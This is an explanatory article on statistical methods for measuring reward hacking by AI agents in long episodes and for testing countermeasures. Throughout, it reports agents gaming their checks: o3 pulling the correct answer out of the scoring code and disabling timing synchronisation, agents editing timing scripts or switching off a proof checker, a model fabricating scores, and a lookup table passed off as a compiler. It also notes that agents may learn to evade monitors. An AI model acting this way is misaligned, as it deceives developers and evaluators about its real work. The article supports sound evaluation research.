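# Measuring reward hacking in long agent episodes when testing countermeasures

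## What a countermeasure study has to measure

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, running commands, reading the results and editing files until it submits something or runs out of time. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of unit tests, small automatic checks whose passing stands in for working code. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the environment instead of doing the intended task. A countermeasure is any change to training, prompt or environment meant to reduce reward hacking. To test a countermeasure, researchers have to count hacks with and without it, which is hard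 when agents work for hours.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a clear case. OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring code worked out the correct answer, ran o3's kernel, compared the two results and timed the run. o3 submitted code that searched the running scoring program for the correct answer and returned it without computing anything. The same code switched off a synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so the kernel seemed to finish almost instantly.

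Misunderstanding does not explain such behaviour very well. After o3 produced a reward-hacking plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, and the agent follows it to a result nobody wanted. In the second, the rule is reasonable, but a gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. An agent that writes code to satisfy a few visible tests and nothing else is an example of the first kind. The kernel belongs mostly to the second, since comparing an answer with the correct one is a sensible rule until the submitted code can reach the correct one. The distinction matters for counting hacks. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that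 hacks with different mechanisms should not be pooled into one rate.

A model under evaluation receives no reward, but METR still uses the term "reward hacking" by convention. It treats cheating on an evaluation as evidence of what the model learned in training, where cheating was rewarded.

### Long episodes

An episode is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from first action to submission or timeout. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 software tasks with time limits of two to ten hours, including porting a large program to another language and building a working spreadsheet application. The median episode took 2,347 steps, where a step is roughly one agent action and the environment's response. During an episode, the agent inspects files, runs commands, edits code and tests its work. The score depends only on the final state of the agent's machine, not on the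 commands or reasoning that led to it.

Grading of this kind gives little information about a long attempt. As *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) points out, an agent that completes most of the work and fails at the last step can get the same score as one that failed from the start. Anyone counting hacks faces the same difficulty from the other side. A full score does not reveal which of two thousand steps earned it, and an exploit that the agent tried and then dropped may leave no mark on the score whatsoever. The evidence is in the transcript: the messages, tool calls, outputs and, where available, written reasoning. (Terms vary. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* counts hundreds of "episodes" inside a single attempt, so the word there must mean something much smaller.)

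Desai and colleagues note that long tasks also give the agent time, and access to the environment, to probe any single check for weaknesses.

### The countermeasures

Researchers have tried four main kinds.

- **Penalties from a monitor during training.** A detector, often a second language model, reads each attempt, and the agent loses reward when the detector flags it.
- **Changed training prompts.** The best-known version is inoculation prompting, which, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes it, rewrites the training prompt to justify the undesired behaviour explicitly, so that the model does not carry the habit over to ordinary prompts.
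- **Hardened environments.** Developers patch the scoring code so that it rejects exploits, ideally, in the account of *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), before those exploits appear in the wild.
- **Instructions at run time.** Someone adds a line to the agent's prompt asking it not to cheat, or to use only methods that the task's designer intended.

Some countermeasures are already in commercial use. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

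If researchers close a loophole and then count hacks on the repaired tasks, a low count may mean only that the loophole is gone, and the agent might cheat just as readily elsewhere. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) patch environments during training, but they also score the trained agents on separate tasks whose loopholes they left open, which gives evidence about the agents' habits.

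### The simplest study

The basic design has two arms, or conditions, that differ only in the countermeasure. The agent attempts the same tasks in both arms, with the same time limits and tools. A human or automated judge then labels each episode as hacked or honest, using the same rule in both arms and preferably without knowing which arm the episode came from. Each arm's hack rate is the fraction of its episodes labeled as hacked, and the difference between the two rates is the estimated effect of the countermeasure.

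A run-time instruction can be tested with this design as it is. A training countermeasure needs an extra stage, in which researchers train two models that differ only in the countermeasure. Two training runs can also come out differently by chance. With only one run per arm, researchers can't separate that chance difference from the countermeasure's effect, even by running more episodes afterwards.

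Studies also need to record how often the agent solves the task honestly, because an agent that gives up after ten minutes has a hack rate of zero.

The design looks less straightforward once someone reads a transcript. In one invented case, an agent has six hours to make a program that reads server logs run ten times faster without changing its output. The agent can see three sample logs and a timing script. A hidden test will run the submission twice on each of several other logs and keep the faster of the two times.

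| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–60 | The agent reads the code and measures where the time goes. |
| 61 | It searches the disk for the hidden test's logs and finds nothing. |
| 140–142 | It stores ready-made answers for the three sample logs, sees the sample checks pass, then deletes the answers with the comment that they would fail on other logs. |
| 310–311 | Still too slow, it edits the timing script so that the clock starts late. |
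| 398–399 | It makes the program save each result to disk and reuse it if the same log comes up again. |
| 400 | It submits. The hidden test has its own clock, so the edited script changes nothing. The saved results make every second run nearly instant, and the submission earns full reward. |

**What to count.** This example can be counted as one hacked episode, up to four hack instances (distinct exploits), or eight hacked steps out of 400 (2%). A countermeasure can affect these counts differently. For example, blocking only the disk search and the edit to the timing script would halve the number of instances, but the episode would still count as hacked.

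**Which partial and disputed cases count.** The disk search failed, the agent withdrew the stored answers itself, and the edited timing script was submitted but had no effect. Only the saved results earned reward, and many engineers would call those ordinary optimisation, since programs routinely reuse earlier results. A strict rule that counts only hacks that earned reward, and treats saved results as fair play, gives zero hacks here, while a loose rule gives four. Separating attempted, shipped and successful hacks resolves many of these disagreements, but not whether using saved results is a hack. Researchers have to decide that before they compare the arms, or the answer they hope for can influence which rule they choose.

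The right labeller depends on the behaviour being labelled. A program that compares files before and after the episode would catch the edited timing script but miss the stored answers, which were gone by the time of submission. A language model that reads and labels transcripts, usually called a judge, could catch both if it picked out the three relevant steps among 400. Labelling the saved results probably takes a person who knows what the program is for. METR has found that human review can be easy when the model spells out its strategy, but that other cases require familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code.

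**How many episodes to run.** One transcript says next to nothing about a rate, and this one took six hours to produce.

Ulurmak and Kurban ask anyone who reports reward hacking for much the same disclosures: the unit of analysis, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and the number of independent runs. They also ask for reports to state whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

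### Errors in the labels

Medicine has standard terms for how well a test distinguishes sick people from healthy ones, and these terms also apply to judges of reward hacking. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman et al., 2021) defines them against a "gold standard", a better but more expensive test whose result is treated as the truth. For hacks, the closest equivalent is careful human reading, which is fallible.

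Suppose reviewers read 1,000 episodes and find hacks in 50. A judge reads the same episodes and flags 40 of those 50, so its sensitivity, the share of real hacks it flags, is 80%. It also flags 19 of the 950 honest episodes, so its false positive rate, the share of honest episodes it flags, is 2%. (Medical papers usually report the complement, 98%, and call it specificity.) Even with a false positive rate this low, 19 of the judge's 59 flags, nearly a third, are wrong, because honest episodes far outnumber hacked ones.

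If researchers tell the judge to flag anything faintly suspicious, it will catch more hacks but also wrongly accuse more honest episodes. Requiring stronger evidence before the judge flags an episode will reduce both the number of hacks caught and the number of false accusations.

A study also cannot assume that the judge is equally sensitive in both arms. METR warns that penalising an agent whenever a monitor catches it may teach the agent to hack in ways the monitor cannot see. Suppose both arms contain 50 hacked episodes, and the judge catches 40 in the arm without the penalty but only 20 in the arm with it, where the hacks are better disguised. Ignoring false positives, the penalty appears to halve the hack rate, even though both arms contain the same number of hacks.

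### Chance

Even with perfect labels, the same agent on the same tasks would give a somewhat different count if researchers ran everything again. A confidence interval expresses how far off the estimate might be for that reason. For a simple rate p measured on n independent episodes, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, as

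√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval as the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Take 20 hacked episodes out of 200. The rate is 10%, the standard error 2.1 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 5.8% to 14.2%.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that, over very many studies, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value if all the assumptions behind them held. The 95% is easy to misread as the chance that the true rate lies between 5.8% and 14.2%. Bad labels break the assumptions, and the computed interval does not show when this has happened.

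A countermeasure study needs an interval for the difference between arms. Suppose the second arm, which has the countermeasure, produces 12 hacked episodes out of 200, or 6%, four points lower than the first arm. If the two arms use separate sets of episodes, the interval for that difference runs from a rise of 1.3 points to a fall of 9.3. The data are therefore consistent with a countermeasure that does nothing and with one that removes most of the hacking.

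Using the same tasks in both arms can narrow this interval. Miller recommends taking the difference task by task, because the agent tends to hack on the same tasks in both arms, and that shared variation then cancels out. Suppose the 200 episodes in each arm are single attempts at the same 200 tasks, and the agent hacks on ten tasks in both arms, on ten only without the countermeasure, and on two only with it. The totals are still 20 and 12, but the interval now runs from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a fall of about 7.4, which excludes zero.

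Power is the probability, calculated before the study, that it will detect a reduction of a given size if that reduction exists. "Detect" usually means that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. If a countermeasure cuts the hack rate from 10% to 5%, a study with 200 independent episodes per arm has a power of slightly under 50%. With 400 episodes per arm, the power rises to about 77%, but at six hours per episode the study would take 4,800 hours of agent time. The sample-size formulas come later, along with the correction for repeated attempts at the same task, which provide less information than the same number of independent episodes.

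Power is for planning a study, and Greenland and colleagues caution against using it to interpret a finished one. If a study with 90% power finds no significant reduction, that doesn't mean the countermeasure has only a 10% chance of working. The confidence interval for the difference is more useful because it shows which reductions are compatible with the data.

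## Counting by episode, by step or by hack

In the invented log-reading case, counting by episode, by hack instance and by step gave three different results. To define these units exactly, suppose a study has N episodes and episode i has nᵢ steps.

| Unit | What to record for episode i | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | Hᵢ = 1 if the episode contains any hack, 0 if not | ΣHᵢ / N | How likely is an attempt to contain a hack? |
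| Hack instance | Kᵢ = number of distinct exploits | ΣKᵢ / N | How many exploits does an average attempt contain? |
| Step | Xᵢ = number of steps that belong to a hack | ΣXᵢ / Σnᵢ | How much of the agent's activity is hacking? |

The instance rate is an average count, so it can exceed 1. All three rates depend on whether the study counts attempted, shipped or successful hacks.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses an indicator like H. Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted exploits in text-based games, such as a file containing the answer to a word puzzle, and their software records every use. For a single game, the indicator is 1 if any action triggered a planted exploit. The agent may play several games in a row while remembering the earlier ones, and the indicator for the sequence is 1 if any game contained a hack. Their hack rate is the expected value of the sequence's indicator,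 which is the long-run share of sequences with at least one hack.

In one experiment, three models each played 20 sequences of ten consecutive Wordle games. Hacking was measured per sequence rather than per game because it often emerges only after the agent has accumulated context. The models often won and lost several games before they found the planted answer. A rate per game would have mixed those early games, which had no hacking, with the later ones.

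The drawback is that a longer sequence gives the agent more chances to score a 1. Roth, Samanta and colleagues used three-game sequences to rank models, and their rates aren't comparable with rates from ten-game sequences. The same problem affects episode rates from any studies whose episodes differ in length.

### From steps to episodes

A simple model connects the risk at each step with the episode rate. Suppose that at every step the agent has the same small probability h of starting a hack, whatever it has done so far. It gets through one step cleanly with probability 1 − h, through two with probability (1 − h)², and through n with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. In all other cases the episode contains a hack, so the episode rate is

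P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

and, solving for h,

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

When hn is small, P is roughly hn. Here h is the chance of *starting* a hack, which differs from the step rate in the table because an exploit that takes 40 steps adds 40 to X but starts only once.

Desai and colleagues found at least one attempted exploit in 13.8% of their 1,300 episodes. At the median episode length of 2,347 steps, that gives an h of about 0.000063, or roughly 6 hacks per 100,000 steps. An agent with this same risk at every step would hack in 0.6% of 100-step episodes and in 47% of 10,000-step episodes. A pilot study on 100-step tasks could therefore find only about six hacks in 1,000 episodes, even though the same agent would hack in almost half of its 10,000-step episodes.

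This estimate of h is crude because it uses a single median for episodes of very different lengths and because the 13.8% pools models whose rates of attempted hacking ranged from 1% to 28.5%.

In survival analysis, the study of the time until an event happens, statisticians call h the hazard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-hazard model to an agent's failure at a task, and measured task length by the time a human would need. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. By the same arithmetic, the agent in the example above would have a 50% chance of staying honest for about 11,000 steps, and an 80% chance for about 3,500.

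### Why a constant risk does not fit

The timing of hacks suggests that researchers can't save money by measuring h on short episodes and calculating the rate for long ones, as they could if the model held.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted reference solutions and test files in 89 terminal tasks and logged when an agent first opened or changed one. Half of these first hacks fell in the first quarter of the episode, and most fell in the first half.

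A constant hazard would spread them out more. When hacks are rare, the first one is about equally likely to fall anywhere, so about a quarter should fall in the first quarter. When hacks are common the share is somewhat higher, because an agent that has already hacked can't have its first hack later on. For an episode rate P, the expected share in the first quarter is

(1 − (1 − P)^(1/4)) / P.

About 26% of the completed episodes under the relevant prompt contained a hack, which gives an expected share of 28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked most often, in 60% of its episodes, which would raise the expected share to only 34%. The observed share was 50%. The exact figure is uncertain because the paper describes the timing curve as covering 160 runs but lists only 113 hacked runs under that prompt. If agents that find the answer finish sooner, the clustering is probably stronger than it looks, because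 a shorter episode moves the hack later on the 0-to-1 scale.

Other results show hacks coming later in the episode. For *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), people marked the stages of each exploit in 314 hacked transcripts from three benchmarks. Reconnaissance started early, but the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the episode and the median first success 76% of the way through, usually after much legitimate work.

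The difference may be mostly due to how a hack is defined. Agents tend to look around the file system when they start, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* counts opening a planted file as a hack. Zheng and colleagues might have marked some of those reads as reconnaissance. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) fits this explanation. It deleted one action at a time from transcripts and recalculated a detector's hack score. In hacked transcripts, actions in the first 20% of the episode accounted for about 54% of the total change in score, and agents usually inspected the tests or scoring code before exploiting them. The 54% figure reflects where the evidence used by the detector appeared, which may be well before the exploit.

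The hazard can also rise at a particular point in the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents chained tasks and found that exploit rates jumped when the chain reached its fifth stage, the first graded against criteria the agent could not check for itself.

### Differences between tasks

Pooling tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant on every task. In a hypothetical set of 100 episodes, half are on tasks with an obvious loophole, where the agent has a 10% chance of starting to hack in each block of 100 steps. The other half are on tasks with no loophole, where it never hacks. In the first block, 5 of the 100 episodes have their first hack, so the pooled hazard is 5%. By the twentieth block, only about 7 of the episodes with a loophole have not yet had a hack, while all 50 of the others remain. The pooled hazard has dropped to 1.2% because most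 of the episodes that could contain a hack have already had their first one.

Real tasks do differ this much. If each of Desai and colleagues' episodes had carried the same 13.8% risk, every one of the 20 tasks would almost certainly have had at least one attempted hack, since agents made 65 attempts at each. Five tasks had none. (Per task, then, the hack rate was 75%.)

Researchers who study agent failure have run into the same problem. In 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objected that the usual data cannot support this conclusion. Those data are curves of success rate against task length, and Zhao proved that a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce a family of them exactly. Some of these curves are also compatible with a hazard that rises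 within each task.

Zhao's remedy of running each task more than once also works for hacks. If each task has a constant hazard, two runs of 1,000 steps will both stay clean as often as one run of 2,000 steps, since either way the agent has 2,000 chances to hack at the same risk. If the hazard falls during the episode, the single long run will stay clean more often, because its second 1,000 steps are safer than its first. Researchers can make this comparison from transcripts if the log records the step at which each hack began.

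The method assumes that runs of the same task are otherwise independent. Zhao warns that runs launched in the same batch may share infrastructure and so resemble each other, which makes the hazard appear to rise. In one release of METR's records of agent successes and failures, Zhao's estimates for five frontier models suggested that the hazard was not falling, under assumptions that could not be verified from the data. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

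### Time to first hack

Instead of assuming a constant hazard, researchers can record the step T at which the first hack begins. The hazard then gets its own value at each step: hₜ is the probability that the first hack begins at step t, given that none began earlier. The episode rate becomes

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ),

which is the earlier formula when all the h's are equal.

T depends on the counting rule as much as the other measures do. The log-reading agent first attempted a hack at step 61 (the disk search), first shipped one at step 310 (the edit to the timing script) and, if saved results count as a successful hack, first succeeded at step 398.

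If an agent reaches its time limit after 900 clean steps, we know that it had not hacked by step 900 but not when it would have. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The Kaplan–Meier method counts the episode as at risk until step 900 and removes it from the calculation afterwards.

In a hypothetical study of 100 episodes with a six-hour limit, no agent finishes the task honestly. Some agents get through fewer steps before time runs out because they run slow commands.

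| Steps | Clean episodes at the start | First hacks | Clean episodes that time out at the end | Hazard for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 80 | 8 | 32 | 10% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10% |

The plain episode rate is 22%. Discarding the 42 episodes that timed out before step 3,000 would raise it to 22 out of 58, or 38%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the successive chances of not hacking, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, to get about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of a hack within 3,000 steps. The 22% figure correctly measures how often agents hack within six hours on those machines.

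*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* retried runs that timed out or crashed and excluded those that still failed. This removed only 42 of 2,225 runs, so it can't have mattered much, but it would matter in longer episodes. Timeouts made up 165 of the 526 failures that Desai and colleagues traced to the agent in a subset of their tasks.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that episodes that timed out would have had the same later risk of cheating as those still running. That is doubtful if agents cheat when they are stuck and short of time. Desai and colleagues did not tell agents the time limit, which should weaken this effect but not remove it.

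An agent that has submitted honestly can no longer hack on that attempt. Treating its episode as censored is fine for estimating the hazard at each step, but the Kaplan–Meier curve would then show how many episodes would be hacked if no agent ever finished honestly, which overstates the actual share. To get the actual share, researchers multiply the hazard at each step by the fraction of all episodes still running without a hack at that point, then add up the results.

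*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival methods to another event, the step at which an agent makes a "claim" and so ends its episode, with censoring after 20 steps. Its regression model suits a comparison of arms as well:

log(hₜ / (1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + βA.

Here αₜ lets the baseline risk vary over time, and A is 1 for episodes with the countermeasure and 0 for the rest. The coefficient β measures how much the countermeasure changes the log-odds of a first hack at any step. With thousands of steps and few hacks, researchers would have to estimate α for blocks of steps, since most single steps would have no hacks.

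The study also reports restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of steps before the event, counted up to a fixed cutoff. Applied to hacks, this measure would reveal a countermeasure that only delays cheating. The episode rate would not change, because an episode counts as hacked whether the agent starts hacking at step 300 or step 1,500.

### When the units disagree

Suppose a test runs 100 episodes with the countermeasure and 100 without it. Twenty episodes contain one hack each without the countermeasure, and 10 contain four each with it. The share of episodes containing a hack halves, from 20% to 10%, while the total number of hacks doubles, from 20 to 40.

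Both counts are correct. Perhaps the countermeasure deterred the agent from cheating in half of the episodes, but in the others it only blocked the easiest exploit, and the agent tried several more. A company worried about false benchmark scores would see an improvement, while a security team that has to investigate each exploit would have twice as much work.

The gap between the units is smaller in real transcripts but still matters. Zheng and colleagues found 419 hack instances in 314 hacked transcripts. Most of those transcripts contained only one, and the 80 that contained more averaged 2.3. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, 359 runs contained a hack, but the counts for the two planted exploits add up to 561 because many agents read both the solution and the tests. Reporting 561 as the number of hacked runs would overstate the true number by more than half.

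### Per-step rates

Per-step rates also have a weakness, because hacking changes the number of steps. Thaman describes a task in which an agent had to find certain records in a large log. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls, but one o3 run found a file of precomputed answers and finished in two. Desai and colleagues report that episodes with attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as honest episodes on the same task.

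For example, suppose an honest episode takes 1,000 steps and a hacked one takes 200, with one hack in each hacked episode. If a countermeasure reduces the number of hacked episodes from 60 to 30 out of 100, the total number of steps rises from 52,000 to 76,000. The number of hacks falls by 50%, but hacks per 100,000 steps fall by 66%, from 115 to 39, because honest episodes take more steps.

Wasted steps have a similar effect. In Desai and colleagues' episodes, between 4% and 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools. One agent made the same call 877 times in a row. A countermeasure that made agents repeat calls more often would lower the step rate without preventing any hacks.

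Steps within an episode are also far from independent. Some of the exploits that Desai and colleagues recorded took 30 to 40 steps or more, so one decision to cheat can produce dozens of hacked steps. Having cheated once also seems to make an agent likely to cheat again. Roth, Samanta and colleagues found that in the ten-game Wordle sequences, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

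When hacked steps cluster in a few episodes, the usual formula greatly understates the standard error of the step rate. Suppose that out of 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, ten contain 40 hacked steps each and the rest contain none. The step rate is 400 out of 100,000, or 0.4%. Treating the steps as 100,000 independent observations gives a standard error of 0.02 percentage points and a 95% interval from 0.36% to 0.44%. But the independent observations are the 100 episodes, ten with a rate of 4% and ninety with a rate of zero. These give a standard error of 0.12 points and an interval from 0.16% to 0.64%, six times as wide.

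The remedy is to calculate one number per episode and analyse those numbers. Thaman follows this logic, counting each stage as one observation when agents do the stages separately and the whole chain as one observation when they do the stages in sequence. Time to first hack mostly avoids the problem, because each episode contributes at most one event and then drops out of the calculation. Episodes on the same task still resemble each other, so the analysis needs a separate correction for that.

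### When repeated actions are one hack

Instance counts depend on where one exploit ends and the next begins. An agent that tries to open a forbidden file, gets an error, changes the permissions and tries again has taken several hacked steps. Counting each try as a new hack would raise the total every time the agent retried the same exploit, and an agent stuck in a loop could produce hundreds.

Zheng and colleagues use a workable rule that counts retries through one channel as a single instance and independent causal routes as separate instances. They call an instance an "exploit episode", which is unrelated to the episodes in this section's formulas. An exploit that needs several weaknesses in sequence also counts as one instance, such as when an agent gains control of a trusted file and then uses it to write its own score. The annotators recorded the links of such a chain in order, under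 one heading.

In one of their cases, the agent had to produce a formal proof. It tried to edit a stored copy of the compiled files but abandoned the idea. Later it switched off the proof checker's central safety check and submitted an invalid proof, which earned full reward. Under the rule, these would count as two attempted hacks because they took separate routes, and only the second was shipped and successful.

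A practical way to apply the rule is to count two actions as one exploit if a single repair would have stopped both. The log-reading agent's four exploits still count separately, since hiding the test logs would not have protected the timing script. A second edit to the timing script at step 350 would not have counted as a fifth.

Hacking steps should be merged into one instance only within the same scored attempt. If an agent reads the planted answer in each of ten Wordle games, it uses the same channel every time but gets ten undeserved wins, and counting them as one instance would leave out nine.

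### Choosing a unit

The episode rate is usually the best main result when comparing two arms on the same tasks with the same limits. Rewards and benchmark scores are assigned to whole episodes, so each episode with a successful hack produces one false score, or one instance of cheating that training may reinforce. The rate also doesn't depend on how evaluators merge repeated actions. But it saturates in long episodes. If a countermeasure halves the hazard from 1 in 1,000 steps to 1 in 2,000, the episode rate over 5,000 steps falls only from 99.3% to 91.8%.

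Time to first hack would show that improvement clearly, because the median doubles from about 690 steps to about 1,390. It is the better choice when most episodes contain a hack, when many time out, or when the arms differ in length. But someone has to locate the first hack in each transcript, which takes more work than judging whether the episode contains one.

Counting individual hacks and grouping them by the loophole used works well for testing hardened environments, because it shows whether agents have moved from a closed loophole to an open one. But it adds a second source of disagreement, because two reviewers can agree that an episode contains cheating and differ on whether it contains two hacks or three.

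Steps are the natural unit for a monitor that reads an agent's actions one at a time and can interrupt it, because its workload and its mistakes grow with the number of steps. Even a monitor that wrongly flags only one honest step in a thousand would raise more than two false alarms in an average honest episode of 2,347 steps.

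## Experiments where hacks are detected automatically

False alarms are less of a problem when a task is designed so that a simple program can detect cheating. Some researchers record forbidden actions, such as opening an answer file. Others score the agent's work on both visible and hidden tests, and treat a lower score on the hidden tests as a sign of hacking. A recorded action is stronger evidence, because honest work can also fail hidden tests.

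### Recording forbidden actions

Roth and colleagues built *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* from 89 tasks in Terminal Bench, a public benchmark in which agents work at a command line. To each task they added a folder named "admin" containing the reference solution, the tests that grade the submission, and a note asking agents not to explore the folder. The setup imitates an accidental leak. Programs called file watchers log every time the agent reads or changes a planted file, and the grading script collects the log at the end, so no person or language model has to interpret the transcript.

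Five agents attempted each task once under each of five prompts, for a total of 2,225 episodes. The episodes cost about $2,500 in total, or a little over a dollar each. The baseline rates come from the unmodified prompt, which doesn't mention cheating.

| Model | Completed episodes | Hacked episodes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 41 | 47.7% | 37–58% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89 | 40 | 44.9% | 35–55% |
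| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 30 | 34.5% | 24–44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88 | 27 | 30.7% | 21–40% |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 20 | 22.7% | 14–31% |

The intervals, calculated with the simple formula for a rate, are too wide to distinguish neighbouring models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 clearly differ.

The watchers count attempted hacks, as defined earlier. They flag an agent that opens the solution, whether it copies the solution or ignores it. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, matched their exact requirements, explained this in its final report and offered to redo the work without the file. That episode counts as hacked. In their earlier study of text games, Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open a planted file out of curiosity. A text search across the whole working directory would probably trigger the watchers too.

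Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark covers more kinds of cheating by applying fixed rules to a log of everything the agent does. Its workspaces follow the common practice in agent testing of leaving grading scripts and precomputed data next to the files the agent needs, with no deliberately planted exploits. The rules flag events such as reading the grader's data or editing a protected file, and the grader recomputes results to detect forged ones. In one task, the agent had to train and evaluate a model, but the visible checker only confirmed that a model file existed and that the report contained the right kinds of numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible scores and submitted an empty model file. The grader caught this by recomputing the results on hidden data.

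Thaman tested 13 models, all since superseded, from four developers. The models' exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted ten versions of each of four multi-step workflows, plus 35 chains in which each stage depends on the previous stage's output. The chains ranged from one to seven stages, with five of each length.

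Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so its rate at one length can move only in steps of 20 percentage points. All 13 models together attempted 65 chains of each length. At length five, where the rate jumps, the average was 8.1%, or about five hacked chains. Thaman found the jump in all four workflows, but its size is very uncertain. Episodes cost between $5 and $50 each, which limited the sample.

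The rules can also be wrong. Thaman read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs and found three false alarms, all borderline cases in which the agent had listed a folder's contents without using them. None of the unflagged runs contained a hack.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. When a random sample of n cases contains no hacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a rule of thumb for the 95% upper limit. Here that is 6%. In the standard environment the rules flagged 6.5% of runs, of which 94%, or 6.1% of all runs, were real hacks by Thaman's audit. If 6% of the unflagged runs were hacks as well, they would add another 5.6% of all runs, and the rules' sensitivity would be

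6.1 / (6.1 + 5.6) = 52%.

So the audit can't rule out that the rules miss almost half of the hacks.

### Comparing visible and hidden scores

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put shortcuts in the data, so an agent can take them without using a forbidden file. The agent receives a table with 50 columns of numbers and must predict a target value for each row. It can check its score on a public test set any number of times, while the researchers keep a second test set hidden.

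In one of the three tasks, the rows come in groups, as if several readings came from the same device. Each group's target includes an offset that the 50 columns can't predict. The groups in the public test set also appear in the training data, so an agent can work out each offset from the training rows and add it to its predictions. The hidden set has new groups, so the offsets learned from the training data don't help there.

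The expected gap can be calculated. Of the variance in the target, 40% comes from a signal in the columns, 40% from the offsets and 20% from noise. With errors measured in standard deviations of the target, a perfect honest model is left with the offset and the noise, and its typical error is √0.6, or 0.77, on both test sets. A model that also estimates each offset from the group's four training rows has a public error of about

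√(0.2 + 0.2/4) = 0.5.

Its hidden error is still 0.77. The difference of 0.27 comes entirely from the shortcut.

In the second task, near-copies of the public test rows appear in the training data with the same answers. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so an honest agent can't score above 50% except by luck. A consistently higher public score means that the agent has fitted its predictions to the public answers.

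Seven agents completed 1,258 runs, and Prasad and colleagues classified 57.1% of them as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the grouped rows, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Half of the runs used a prompt that warned against such shortcuts, and in the other half the rate was 60.2%. Rates by agent ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5's rate was low partly because 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. In the rest, its rate was 46.8%.

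The labels came from two language models that judged every run, not from an automatic check, and the 57.1% is the average of their verdicts. The judges saw the agent's code, its actions, and its public and hidden scores, and their instructions allowed them to label a run as reward hacking based only on the gap between those scores. On the two tasks with numerical targets, the median gap was 1.005 in runs labelled as hacking and 0.012 in the rest. Prasad and colleagues describe this match between labels and gaps as a coherence check, since the judges had already seen the scores.

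Treating a gap between public and hidden scores as proof of hacking can also mislabel honest work. The smallest version of the grouped task has 80 training rows from 20 groups. With 50 columns, an ordinary linear regression can match every group's average exactly, including its offset, even if the agent never considers the groups. That regression would do well on the public set and badly on the hidden one. The same is true of the near-copies. This might help explain why the overall hacking rate was 70.7% with 100 rows and 47.9% with 100,000, although the rate for the grouped rows did not follow that pattern.

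### The gap as a continuous measure

A gap doesn't have to become a yes-or-no label. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build 30 programs from scratch. The smallest was a parser, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features, so a database that can join tables, group rows and filter results separately may have to do all three in one query. The gap is

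Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where each s is the share of tests passed. The hidden tests require nothing that the written specification leaves out, and a correct program passes both sets.

Some of the largest gaps come from blatant cheating. One agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. It submitted a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it had a better visible score.

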